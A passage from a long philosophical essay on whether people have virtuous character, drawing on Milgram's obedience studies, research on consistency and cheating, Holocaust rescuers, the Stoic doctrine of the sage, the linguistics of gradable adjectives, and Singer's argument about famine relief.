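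| The learner is the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| The participant chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

Milgram's volunteers were clearly not sadists, because almost none of them gave the strongest shocks when they could choose the level themselves. The number who obeyed to the end fell from 26 to 20 when only the actors changed, so small differences between groups of 40 are weak evidence.

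Critics have also asked whether the participants believed they were hurting anyone. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) analyses an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed the learner was in pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions. Most of the obedient participants said they had gone on because they didn't think the learner was being harmed.

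Doris, Niemi and Machery defended Milgram in *True believers* (2024). In the Scientific American article *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they report that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient participants believed this to a very similar degree. They also ask why so many participants were visibly distressed if they knew nobody was in pain.

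The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. A difference can run in the same direction in 18 of 23 versions and still be small. The obedient participants' later statements are also weak evidence of what they thought at the time, because a man who has just learned that he would have electrocuted someone has a strong reason to say he never believed the shocks were real. Doubt probably explains some of the obedience, but the idea that ordinary people are reliably compassionate can be defended only if doubt explains most of it.

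More recently, researchers have disagreed about why people went on. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam have argued that the obedient participants identified with the experimenter and thought they were serving science, rather than following orders blindly. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, describes a study by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy that counts against this. They listened to recordings of 136 sessions and checked whether participants followed the rules of the memory test. Obedient participants broke a rule in 48.4 per cent of the steps that ended in a shock. They often read out the next question while the learner was screaming, so he could not have heard it. Participants who eventually refused broke a rule in 30.6 per cent of the steps before they stopped.

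People who cared about the science would presumably have cared whether the learner could hear the questions. The comparison with the refusers is weaker evidence, because everyone broke fewer rules early on and the refusers left before the later stages. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the experimenter's silence as the test broke down was a kind of coercion. This is hard to establish from recordings, which don't show whether people skipped steps because they panicked, forgot or wanted to get it over with.

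### Can people be consistent if situations matter so much?

Pressure could change how everyone behaves and still leave the differences between people in place. Seasons work this way. Nearly everyone wears less in July than in January, but the people who feel the cold most in January are usually the ones who take a jumper to the beach. Being late might make every seminarian less likely to stop and help, but those most willing to stop when they have time might still be the most willing when they are late.

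Darley and Batson could not find out whether this was so, because they tested each student only once. The same is true of the other three experiments. All four measured how a situation affects a group, but to learn whether individuals are consistent, researchers have to follow the same people across situations.

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested the honesty of thousands of American schoolchildren in the 1920s. A child's honesty in one situation had a correlation of only about 0.20 with the same child's honesty in another, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Situationists often cite this result. But a single act is a poor sample of how someone behaves, and averages over many occasions are much more reliable. If any two occasions have a correlation of *r*, then two averages of *n* occasions each have a correlation of *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.2 and 25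 occasions in each average, the correlation is about 0.86.

Researchers have found roughly this pattern. *Moral Character* (2025), a chapter in a handbook edited by Bertram Malle and Philip Robbins, describes a study in which Peter Meindl and colleagues (2015) asked students about their behaviour repeatedly for nine days. Students' reports of how honest, compassionate or fair they had been predicted their reports later the same day, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.74. Averages from one half of the study predicted averages from the other half even better (0.66 to 0.97). Consistent self-flattery could also produce high correlations, but Kathryn Bollich and colleagues (2016) had other people classify snippets of participants' recorded speech and still found correlations above 0.47 for behaviours such as showing gratitude, blaming and being condescending.

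Doris can accept all this, because people usually mean more by a virtue than a good average. A surveyor who tells the truth in 95 reports out of 100 has a high average, but has still misled five families about the dry rot in their houses. In his later work, Doris points out that measures of personality typically correlate at no more than 0.3 with what people do across different situations (Romero 2025, *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble*). A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in their behaviour, and Doris thinks a virtue should account for much more.

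Situations do not predict behavior much better than personality does. David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) converted several classic situationist results, including those of Milgram and of Darley and Batson, into correlations and got figures of around 0.4. Romero thinks Doris's best argument is that personality matters less, and situations matter more, than people *expect*, but he adds that Doris would have to measure what people expect. Milgram did so in one case by describing his experiment to psychiatrists, and about 500 times as many people obeyed as they had predicted.

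### Repeated chances to cheat

Observing the same people facing several temptations would be better than relying on what they report. Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, paid 63 students small amounts for their performance in three tasks. In the first, the students said whether they could find a difference between two pictures, though half the pairs were identical. In the second, they counted how many balls they had thrown into a bucket, and in the third they timed how long they could hold a chin-up. The students thought nobody was watching the last two tasks, but a hidden camera recorded them.

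Eight students (13 per cent) never overstated their performance, while 44 per cent did so in one task, 27 per cent in two, and 16 per cent in all three. Leisge and colleagues concluded that each person's dishonesty was fairly stable, based on a statistical test that did not detect more than a small amount of variation. With a group of 63, that result is weak evidence of stability.

About half the students cheated in each of the three tasks. If every student had tossed a coin each time to decide whether to cheat, we would expect about 12.5 per cent never to cheat, 37.5 per cent to cheat once, 37.5 per cent twice and 12.5 per cent every time. The actual results were close to this, so we can't tell whether the eight students who never cheated were honest people or just happened to be honest three times in a row. Also, not every overstatement was a lie, since someone can miscount by one ball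 or misread a clock by a second.

### A curve instead of a line

de Bruin, Zaal and Jeurissen (2023), in *Pitting Virtue Ethics Against Situationism*, tried to defend virtue with data of their own. They reasoned that if situationists are right, good behaviour should decline steadily as pressure increases. If people have virtues, it should stay fairly level through the pressures of ordinary life, which people have had practice in resisting, and fall steeply only when the pressure becomes extreme. They surveyed 490 employees of one financial company and 522 of another about their moral courage at work and the pressure on them to break rules. In both companies, the answers fitted a curve with a flat middle better than a straight line.

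Pettit's account of honesty would lead us to expect a curve like this, because he thinks an honest person will resist ordinary inconvenience but not every conceivable threat. But the surveys do not show that any individual behaves this way. Each employee answered only once, so the curve compares different people under different amounts of pressure. The researchers also did not control the pressure, and timid employees may notice it more than brave ones. Doris could accept the curve too, since his view does not require behaviour to get worse at a constant rate.

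### Is virtue simply rare?

The most common reply to Harman and Doris is that Aristotle never thought most people were virtuous. He wrote that "the many naturally obey fear, not shame", and Plato had no higher opinion of them. If virtue is rare, it is not surprising that most of Milgram's participants lacked it.

This reply successfully defends Aristotle, because the experiments cannot refute a theory that never predicted that most people would do well. But anyone who makes it concedes the first stage of Harman and Doris's argument, and virtue becomes less useful for explaining what ordinary people do. In his 2002 book, Doris was already more concerned with whether an ideal that so few people reach can guide the rest. The reply also doesn't reassure someone who wonders how easily their friends could be led to do wrong, because it implies that those friends are probably not virtuous.

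### Do the experiments test the wrong thing?

Other philosophers say the experiments should test judgement rather than behaviour. Rachana Kamtekar (2004) argued that people who have a virtue will not always do the same thing, and that an observer who doesn't know what they are trying to do may wrongly think them inconsistent. A related suggestion is that another virtue got in the way of compassion, since the late seminarians had promised to give a talk and people were waiting for them. Darley and Batson themselves thought that some of the students who hurried past were torn between helping the man in the doorway and helping the experimenter who was relying on them.

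This is a reasonable defence of the seminarians, and of anyone who honestly misread the situation. It cannot explain the dime, if that effect is real, because finding ten cents gives nobody a reason to help. It is not very convincing about Milgram's participants either. Cooperating with a scientist may be generally good, but a person with good judgement would see that it does not justify torturing a man who is begging to leave. Many participants seem to have seen this, since they protested and sweated, but they pressed the switch anyway. They look more like Aristotle's weak-willed man than like people following a different virtue.

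John Sabini and Maury Silver (2005) offered a less flattering explanation. They thought that people in these experiments are confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves, without realizing how powerful this fear is. A student who rushes into the next room to help may find a woman who has only dropped a book. If Sabini and Silver are right, the situation works through character rather than bypassing it, because people carry a reluctance to make a scene with them everywhere. People who have been warned about this reluctance may be able to resist it, but the explanation does not make the students compassionate.

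### Mixed traits

Christian Miller agrees with Aristotle's defenders that virtue is rare, and with Doris that most people are not compassionate, but he still thinks people have global traits. According to Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment*, Miller thinks most people have *mixed* traits, which lead them to behave well in some situations and badly in others. A woman with a mixed helping trait might help when she feels guilty, or when she is in a good mood and wants to stay in it, but not when she is afraid of looking foolish. Someone who understood her would find her behaviour quite predictable, even though it may look erratic.

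For Miller, a compassionate person will at least typically try to help when the need is obvious and helping takes very little effort. He surveyed dozens of experiments on helping and concluded that most people do not meet even this low standard. Since most of our words for character name virtues and vices, he thinks we are usually wrong when we call our friends kind or cruel.

Westra objects that if we were usually wrong about people's character, we would disagree much more than we do. He imagines doctors who know of only two viruses, while most of their patients have a third that sometimes causes the symptoms of one and sometimes those of the other. Different doctors would often give the same patient different diagnoses. But when psychologists ask people to rate their own honesty and humility, and ask their acquaintances to rate them on the same questionnaire, the two sets of answers correlate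 at about 0.43 to 0.54, and people agree more the better they know each other. Acquaintances' ratings also predict how fairly someone will divide money in an experiment.

This is good evidence that people differ in real and lasting ways. It does not establish that anyone is compassionate or honest, because people can agree about who is *more* honest even if no one is honest enough to count as an honest person. Two teachers may agree about which of their pupils is best at French even if none of the pupils can hold a simple conversation in it. Miller could say that we rank our friends accurately but are wrong to call the highest-ranked ones virtuous.

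Westra's better argument is that nearly all the experiments test whether people help strangers, whereas we mostly judge people's compassion by how they treat their friends, relatives and colleagues. He predicts that people help those they know much more often. In a little-known version of Milgram's experiment, only 3 of 20 participants went to 450 volts when the learner was someone they knew well, which gives this prediction some support. But a person who is kind only to friends falls short of what many philosophers mean by compassion. Westra answers that this objection is to our ordinary idea of compassion, not to our skill in applying it, though a stranger like the one in the Good Samaritan story still needs help as much as a friend would.

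### People who refused

These experiments show how most people behave, and it is reasonable to ask how the best people behave. Fourteen of the 40 men in Milgram's fifth experiment refused to go on to 450 volts. *The Perils of Obedience* describes a woman Milgram tested, a medical technician he calls Gretchen Brandt, who stopped at 210 volts. When the experimenter told her that she had no choice, she answered that they were there of their own free will. She was calm and polite throughout. She had grown up in Nazi Germany, and when Milgram's team asked whether that had affected her, she said that perhaps she had seen too much pain.

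She had also given more than a dozen shocks before she stopped, including several after the learner had asked to leave. Milgram described another refuser, an engineer, who stopped at 255 volts and blamed himself for not stopping at the learner's first complaint. Dominic Packer (2008) found that refusers were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out, so many of them were probably responding to his wishes and not just to his pain. They deserve credit for that, though they believed they had already hurt him.

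The people who refused were also influenced by the situation. When two other teachers refused first, 36 of 40 participants refused too. When someone else pressed the switch, only three of the 40 refused. Milgram used different people in each version, but if the groups were similar, most of those who refused to shock the learner themselves would have kept reading out the questions while another person did it. At most, about one in thirteen would have refused in both roles. Even they might have given in to a more frightening authority, or for a cause they believed in.

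Refusing is not always a sign of goodness, either. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed orders to give other people real, though much milder, shocks. Of those 27, only 21 refused out of concern for others.

### People who rescued Jews

People who hid Jews under Nazi rule faced a far harder test, since in occupied Poland the Germans could execute a rescuer's whole family. *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), by Samuel and Pearl Oliner, compared interviews with 406 rescuers and 126 people who had lived in the same countries but rescued no one. Rescuers more often felt responsible for people outside their own group, and more often remembered parents who had reasoned with them instead of hitting them. More than 70 per cent said they had decided to help within minutes, and 80 per cent had consulted nobody.

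Kristen Monroe, who also interviewed rescuers, found that many of them denied having made a choice and asked her what else they could have done. They may have been describing the kind of moral incapacity that makes Clara say "I can't" when a seller offers her a bribe. If so, they are the best real examples we have of people who could not have done wrong, at least on that occasion.

But saying "I had no choice" does not show that a person is good, since people who took part in the murders said it too. Milgram's experimenter told reluctant teachers that they had no choice, and many accepted this, but Gretchen Brandt refused to continue because she thought she did have a choice. The rescuers were also speaking decades later, and a decision that frightened them at the time may have come to seem inevitable.

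The Oliners interviewed people because they had rescued someone, so they could not tell how many equally kind people failed to help. Chance also played a part. About two-thirds of the rescuers first helped because someone asked them to. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish (2000) reanalysed the Oliners' data and found that being asked made people much more likely to help, even after allowing for differences in personality. Some people who never rescued anyone might have done so if someone had asked them.

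Not all rescuers were good in other ways. Oskar Schindler, who saved more than a thousand Jews, was a member of the Nazi party who had come to Poland to make money from the war, and he was repeatedly unfaithful to his wife. He showed extraordinary courage as a rescuer, but people who knew him only as a husband would have judged him differently.

A long record of resisting temptation is better evidence than one brave act, but it has limits. If someone resists 300 separate temptations of the same kind, we can be about 95 per cent confident only that they would give in to fewer than one in a hundred. That estimate doesn't apply to temptations of a different kind. Some people who had hidden Jews for months sent them away when the neighbours became suspicious and a search seemed likely. They had been willing to risk their own lives but could not bring themselves to risk their children's. Many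 rescuers who never sent anyone away did not face that choice.

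## If only a flawless person counts as good, is anyone good?

Many of us would say that the people who hid Jews for months, then sent them away when a search seemed likely, were good people who gave way under terrible pressure. The Stoics held that only a perfectly virtuous person is virtuous at all, so they would have called these people vicious, along with nearly all the rescuers who never sent anyone away.

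*Stoic Virtue* (Siscoe, 2020) collects the ancient reports of this doctrine. The Stoics held that the sage is as virtuous as Zeus. Alexander of Aphrodisias, a follower of Aristotle, compared the sage with the phoenix, and Cicero wrote that a mule gives birth more often than a sage comes into existence. For the Stoics, anyone who is not a sage is vicious, because "nothing is between virtue and vice", and getting close to virtue is not the same as having it. They compared this to drowning, since a man an arm's length below the surface of the sea is drowning just as much as one five hundred fathoms down, and to blindness, since a puppy about to open its eyes is as blind as a newborn one. Chrysippus added that a traveller one furlong from Canopus is no more in the city than one a hundred furlongs away.

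The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that Alexander and Plutarch, who report the phoenix and drowning man comparisons, were hostile to the Stoics. But the puppy comparison comes from Cicero, who had some sympathy for the Stoics' high moral tone, so the Stoics' opponents probably did not invent the doctrine.

The Stoics held that virtue has no degrees, just as a straight stick cannot become any straighter. This is compatible with Chrysippus's view that a sage can lose virtue, since a straight stick can still be bent.

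### Three objections

The most obvious objection is that we call ordinary people honest, brave and good all the time, and often seem to be right. Another is that some imperfect people are much better than others. The philosopher Lawrence Becker complained that on the Stoic view serial killers and "mild-mannered reporters" are equally vicious. The third concerns moral progress, which the Stoics believed in. They called a person who is making it a *prokoptōn*. In one of Cicero's dialogues, Cato describes five stages, and only the last takes a person from vice to virtue. But if everyone in the first four stages is simply vicious, it is hard to see what progress they have made.

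The Stoic images suggest a reply to the last two objections. The man an arm's length below the surface is drowning, but he is closer to the air than the man on the sea bed, and the blind puppy will soon be able to see. In each image the condition is all or nothing, but one can be nearer to or further from escaping it.

Chrysippus seems to have used this distinction when he said that some fear, grief and deception harms us without making us worse. In Stoic theory, everything an imperfect person does comes from vice and therefore harms them, even if it brings them closer to virtue. So Shogry, in *Stoic Apatheia Reconsidered*, takes "making worse" to mean moving someone further away from virtue. His main example is Alcibiades, an Athenian aristocrat whom Socrates made cry over his own bad character. Alcibiades was right that his character was bad but, on Shogry's reading, wrong to think misery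 was the appropriate response. He was still better placed to improve than if he had wept over lost money.

This is partly a reconstruction, but it shows how the Stoics could rank people who were all vicious. It does not explain why we seem to be right when we call our friends good.

### Tall and straight

Siscoe answers all three objections with a distinction from linguistics. Linguists call adjectives like "tall" and "straight" gradable because one tree can be taller than another and one road can be straighter than another. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally classify these adjectives by whether their scale has an end and whether the standard for applying them depends on the context.

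Siscoe argues that "virtuous" works like "straight" and "vicious" like "bent". "Straight" names the end of its scale in every context, so a line that bends by one degree isn't straight. "Bent" covers any departure from that end, however slight. "Tall", by contrast, has a scale with no upper end and a standard that shifts with context. A tall seven-year-old is much shorter than a short basketball player. On this view, a virtuous person has no vice at all, and the smallest vice makes a person vicious, as the Stoics said.

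On this view, everyday praise is loose talk. When only a few hundred people turn up to a match, we say the stadium is empty, which is strictly false but close enough for the purpose. If builders are about to demolish the stadium, "empty" has to mean that nobody is inside. Similarly, we can call Clara honest when choosing a surveyor, even though this is strictly false if she has the slightest tendency to deceive people.

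Comparisons still make sense, because one bent rod can be straighter than another. Clara can be more honest than Bruno even if neither is honest. Someone who gradually overcomes her faults also makes progress, just as a rod gets straighter with each blow of a smith's hammer but stays bent until the last one.

Siscoe does not claim that the Stoics would have accepted this explanation, and they might well have objected to part of it. According to Diogenes Laertius, they denied that one man could be more just than another, but Siscoe needs to say that this is possible among imperfect men. Julia Annas, who had objected that the Stoics could not tell mediocre people from horrendous ones, later suggested that they could speak of degrees of progress towards virtue without saying that virtue itself has degrees, which suits their view better.

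### Does "virtuous" work like "straight"?

Siscoe supports the comparison with several tests, which he develops further in *The Demandingness of Virtue* (2020). One test is to ask someone to point to one of two things. If two small heaps of sand are on the floor and someone asks you to point to the tall one, you point to the taller. If two sticks are bent and someone asks you to point to the straight one, the request is odd, even if one is less bent. Now suppose Mark has told four white lies this week and Susan has told two. Siscoe thinks "Point to the honest person" is also odd, and becomes acceptable only if Susan has told none.

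This suggests that we do not lower the standard of honesty just to pick out one of two liars. But the standard could be fixed below perfection, since the request would be odd under any fixed standard that both of them failed to meet. If Mark were a swindler and Susan had told one white lie since Christmas, most people could point to the honest one at once. Siscoe can call that loose talk, but someone who thinks Susan is honest enough to count as honest can explain it just as well without saying anyone has spoken falsely.

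Another test uses an ancient puzzle called the sorites. One centimetre never seems to make the difference between a long road and a road that isn't long. Anyone who accepts this can shorten a long road by a centimetre again and again, and will have to keep calling it long even when only a metre is left. A stick with a bend of exactly one degree raises no such puzzle, because straightening it by one degree makes it straight. Siscoe thinks that, in the same way, a woman who is disposed to tell just one lie becomes honest if she loses that disposition. But people who think she was already honest will deny that she *becomes* honest, so the test will persuade only those who already agree with Siscoe.

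Siscoe also argues that a speaker can use a word like "pure" to demand an exact standard, but not a word like "long". A jeweller can reject twenty-two-carat gold by saying that the gold for these rings needs to be pure. But Siscoe thinks a builder who needs a hundred-foot girder cannot reject a ninety-foot one by saying that he needs a *long* girder. "Honest" seems to behave like "pure", since an intelligence agency might reject a very honest candidate for failing to mention a former marriage, explaining that it needs someone honest. However, many English speakers would accept what the builder said. The agency may also just be applying a higher standard than usual because spies have unusual opportunities to deceive people.

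The test that causes Siscoe the most trouble involves the word "completely". We can say that a stick is completely straight, but not that a road is completely long. Similarly, "completely honest" and "completely just" sound natural, but "completely generous" and "completely courageous" do not. Perhaps generosity has no upper limit, because however much someone gives, they could give more. If so, it is unclear what a perfectly virtuous person would be like. Siscoe considers whether virtue might require perfection in some respects and only a good enough standard in others. Then, of two completely virtuous people, one could be more generous without being more virtuous. He admits that this would be surprising, and concludes only that *some* virtues require perfection.

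Other tests count directly against him. We contradict ourselves if we say that a glass is full but could be fuller, though not if we say that Natalia is tall but could be taller. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz (2017), in *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives*, point out that moral words behave like "tall" here. We can say that an act was ethical but could have been more ethical, or that giving to a charity is virtuous and volunteering for it is more virtuous.

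Faroldi and Soria Ruiz found that moral words resemble "straight" in other ways. For example, "perfectly ethical" sounds natural. But so does "perfectly healthy", which roughly means healthy in every respect, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, rather than as healthy as anyone could be. They conclude that moral words probably belong with "tall", except that comparing someone with a particular group doesn't change the standard. "Tall for a five-year-old" sets a new standard for "tall", but "generous for a miser" suggests that the person isn't generous. Most of their examples are about acts, and the standard for people might be different.

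Väyrynen (2026), in *High Standards*, defends a position between these two. He argues that the moral sense of "good" sets a demanding standard, but not the maximum. This makes it easier to understand why we praise people for doing more than morality requires. If only the best possible act were good, no act could be better than a good one.

Even the idea that everyday praise is loose talk needs more defence. People who say that a slightly bent stick is straight usually think they have said something true. Dinges (2023) argues that no existing theory of loose talk can explain this if "straight" means perfectly straight, and offers a revised theory that he thinks can. So Siscoe may be right about loose talk, but he cannot simply take an explanation of it from linguistics.

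Siscoe also needs "vicious" to mean "not virtuous", as "bent" means "not straight". But as he says, some pairs of words do not work this way. A half-full glass is neither full nor empty. Ordinary speakers seem to treat "virtuous" and "vicious" like "full" and "empty", since hardly anyone would call Susan vicious because of two white lies. Aristotle also placed continent and weak-willed people between the virtuous and the vicious. So even if only a perfect person is virtuous, it does not follow that everyone else is vicious.

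Siscoe shows that the Stoics can say everything they wanted to say without contradicting themselves, but not that they were right. Facts about English could not show that on their own. Even if "good" meant "flawless", people would still want to know which of their flawed neighbours they could trust with a key, and they would need another word for the trustworthy ones.

### A flawless record and a good one

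Some arithmetic shows how much more it takes to be flawless than to be very reliable. Suppose that in the course of her career Clara faces 100 occasions when it would pay her to lie, and that she has a 1 per cent chance of giving in each time. Suppose also that the occasions are independent, so that what she does on one makes no difference to the others. Her chance of telling the truth every time is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

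0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So although she resists 99 per cent of her temptations on average, she has only a 37 per cent chance of finishing with a flawless record. To have a 90 per cent chance, she would need a failure rate *p* such that

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.9

This makes *p* about 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. She would have to fail about a tenth as often as she does now. Even then, she would have only about a 35 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 such occasions without a lie.

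A good record is much easier to achieve than a flawless one. Suppose a surveyor counts as honest if she tells the truth on at least 95 of 100 occasions. If she has a 3 per cent chance of lying each time, she has about a 92 per cent chance of meeting this standard, but less than a 5 per cent chance of a flawless record. She can lie nearly thirty times as often as someone who must be flawless and still be about as likely to meet her own standard. Her clients may think this standard is too low, since she could deceive five of them and still meet it.

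Real temptations are not independent. Clara's lapses might all come in the month after her husband's death, when grief affects everything she does. When failures bunch together, flawless records become more common even if the average failure rate stays the same. In the extreme case, one surveyor in 100 lies every time and the other 99 never lie. The average failure rate is still 1 per cent, but 99 per cent of the surveyors have flawless records.

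One lapse can also make another more or less likely. Clara may find it easier to lie a second time, or she may be so ashamed of the first lie that she becomes more careful. People have some control over which temptations they face. A man who can't resist gambling may have a perfect record because he never goes near a casino.

The Stoics would not have called everyone with a flawless record a sage. If many surveyors each faced 100 temptations to lie, with a 1 per cent chance of giving in each time, more than a third of them would retire without having lied, though any of them could easily have done so. A sage has no chance of failing while she remains a sage, however many tests she faces.

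### Good enough

Christine Swanton and Daniel Russell think that a person can be virtuous without being anything like a sage. Swanton defines a virtue as a disposition to respond to things "in an excellent or good enough way". Russell says that someone who is virtuous enough is genuinely virtuous, although not perfectly. These are threshold views, and Simonides seems to have held something similar if Beresford has put his lines in the right order. On such a view, our friends are above the threshold, so it is literally true that they are good.

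If a person can be good without being flawless, someone has to say how virtuous a good person must be. Swanton thinks the threshold varies with the context, because scarcity, catastrophe and evil make full virtue hard to attain. Siscoe uses the Stoics of ancient Rome, who tolerated slavery, as an example. Annas says they were not fully virtuous for that reason, but on a view like Swanton's, a Roman could still have been virtuous if he was good enough for his circumstances. Lisa Tessman goes further than Annas and argues that unjust people are fairly ordinary, because most people help to keep oppressive arrangements going and find it hard to unlearn the habits that go with them.

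If we lower the standard for being good to allow for someone's circumstances, it matters a great deal which circumstances we count. Seneca, a Stoic and one of the richest men in Rome, told masters to dine with their slaves and treat them as friends, but he went on owning slaves. We might lower the standard for him because it was hard for a Roman even to imagine a society without slavery. We would then be allowing for difficulty, as we do when we judge a rescuer who gave way to terror. But if we lower it because his neighbours treated their slaves worse, we are letting his neighbours decide how good he had to be, and his slaves would have had good reason to object.

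In *Comparative Morality*, McGinn examines a view that makes goodness purely comparative, so that an action is good if it is morally better than most actions. Applied to people, this would have the strange result that fewer than half could ever be good, however much everyone improved. A petty thief could also become good without changing, if enough of his honest neighbours moved away.

Russell offers a better answer. He thinks our practical purposes determine how virtuous someone must be to count as good, just as they determine how full a glass must be to count as full enough. He also thinks we need some idea of perfect virtue to know what we want enough of. Parents looking for a babysitter will insist on patience and may not care whether she is brave. When we ask whether someone is a good person, our purpose is usually broader, such as deciding whether to rely on them, make friends with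 them or hold them up as an example to our children. These purposes can require different standards, so two people who know all the same facts about a man may disagree about whether he is good without either being mistaken.

We may be tempted to draw no line between people who are good and people who aren't. Rosalind Hursthouse says that whether an adult has a particular virtue is a matter of degree. Someone could go further and say that there are no good people, only better and worse ones. Alastair Norcross takes this view of actions in *Morality by Degrees* (2020), arguing that some are better than others but that there is no further fact about which are right.

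If goodness comes only in degrees, nobody has to decide how good a person must be to count as good. An employer or a friend can still set a threshold for a particular decision, just as a fairground can set a minimum height for a ride without deciding who is tall. Someone who holds this view could even agree with a Stoic about every comparison between two people and disagree only about whether the top of the scale deserves a special name. But we want to know more than how people compare. Someone thinking of marrying Bruno, for example, would not be much reassured to learn that he is better than a surveyor who lies every day.

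### One grave wrong

Suppose a surgeon treats his patients with skill and kindness for thirty years and saves about a thousand of them. Then he quietly kills one for an inheritance. Hardly anyone would say he is still a good man because he saved the others.

The Stoics would agree that he is vicious, but they would have said so even before the murder, when he had only been short with a nurse. They can add that he is now much further from virtue, but not that he stopped being good when he committed the murder, because in their view he was never good.

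If there are only degrees of goodness, we have to decide how far the murder lowers him. If we add up the good and harm he has done, he may still be one of the best people in town. A defender of degrees can reply that we are ranking his character, not his results. Curing patients was his job and brought him money and respect, so it showed less about his character than killing one of them did. This is reasonable, but it depends on how we weigh kindness in ordinary circumstances against cruelty when there is a fortune to gain, and people may never agree about that.

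A threshold view gives a clearer answer if it sets a minimum for each important trait instead of averaging them. A good person might have to meet every minimum, just as a student who has to pass every subject cannot make up for failing chemistry by excelling in French. The surgeon's kindness then cannot make up for his readiness to kill for money. A surgeon who once snapped at a nurse can still be good, because the minimum for patience allows for occasionally losing his temper.

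On this version, a good person can fail fairly often in small things but must be close to flawless in the gravest. That is less demanding than it sounds, because few people ever come close to murdering anyone. But some people may have avoided it partly through luck, because they were never put under enough pressure. In Milgram's experiments, many ordinary volunteers obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks.

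On a threshold view, it can also matter why someone did wrong and how long ago. The rescuer who sent a family away to protect her own children may have done something terrible and still cared what happened to the family. A man who killed someone in a robbery at nineteen may be gentle and honest at sixty. If virtue is a disposition, he can be a good man now even if he wasn't one then. His victim's parents may be unable to call him good, and they could be right that he has no right to expect it of them.

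## Can people be required to meet a standard almost no one meets?

Most people never kill anyone, so they can easily meet a minimum standard that forbids murder, but one that also forbade letting strangers die would be much harder to meet. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that nearly everyone in a rich country does wrong by buying things they don't need while other people die for lack of food, shelter or medical care. He was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees.

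### Singer's argument

Singer's argument has three premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money for famine relief.

Singer thinks people ought to give until giving more would mean sacrificing something comparably important. He also offers a moderate version of this principle, on which we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. For example, a man who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though he will get his clothes muddy. Singer thinks it makes no difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, or whether other people nearby are doing nothing.

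Suppose Nadia takes home £30,000 a year. She spends £20,000 on rent, food, heating and getting to work, £4,000 on her daughter's piano lessons and visits to her elderly parents, and £6,000 on clothes, restaurants and holidays. On the moderate version, she ought to give away most of the £6,000, but she can probably keep the lessons and the visits. On the strong version, she has to give up the lessons too, because they matter less than another child's life. She should also move to a cheaper flat and keep giving until another pound would cause her family as much suffering as it would relieve. Singer accepts that this would leave her nearly as poor as the refugees. She could keep what she needs to stay healthy and go on earning, since otherwise she would soon have less to give.

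The second premise is harder to accept than the pond case suggests. The man has one child to rescue, but Nadia can save someone every month until she retires. Giving up one restaurant meal is not a morally significant loss, but giving up all such pleasures for life might be. If so, she could accept the moderate version and still keep part of the £6,000.

She might also say that she need only give her fair share of £5, because the refugees would have enough if everyone in her position gave that much. Singer answers that this would be a good argument if everyone else were giving £5, but they aren't. Anja Karnein makes a similar point with two drowning children and two swimmers, one of whom walks away. Tessman (2016), in *Moral Failure*, agrees with Karnein that the remaining swimmer must rescue both children, since the second child is not to blame for the other swimmer's unfairness to her.

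Hardly anyone gives as much as even the moderate version of Singer's standard seems to require. One response is that the standard must therefore be false. Singer thinks it is true and that nearly everyone fails to meet it. A third possibility is that it is an ideal people can admire without having a duty to meet it.

### "Ought implies can"

People who reject such a standard often appeal to the principle that *ought implies can*, which means that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. Singer can accept this principle, because he says only that we should prevent what is in our power to prevent. That doesn't require anyone to save all the refugees, which is impossible. Nadia is able to live on £20,000 a year, though she would find it very hard.

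A duty can be very hard to carry out, as when a woman has to testify against her own brother. Still, some sacrifices seem too great to be duties. Most people think nobody has a duty to give a stranger a kidney, although many people could. Nadia can say the same about living in poverty, but then she is objecting to the size of the sacrifice, and she has to explain why it outweighs other people's lives.

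She can't use either defence for the restaurant meal she could easily skip this week but won't. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, points out that he will never dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he easily could. Likewise, the fact that people will never meet a standard does not show that they can't.

People who cannot bring themselves to do something are a harder case. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, describes Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the roadside because he is too selfish to wrap it up and put it out for collection. Bill says he has no duty to stop because he cannot make himself stop. Estlund replies that a person who would tend to succeed at something by trying and not giving up is able to do it. Bill would succeed, so he is able to stop, and his selfishness does not cancel his duty.

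Bill's plea would still fail if everyone else were just as selfish. Estlund imagines the whole human race lining up behind him with the same plea. Each of them should get the same answer as Bill. If human nature could cancel a duty to be less selfish, it could also cancel a duty not to be cruel, supposing people were cruel by nature.

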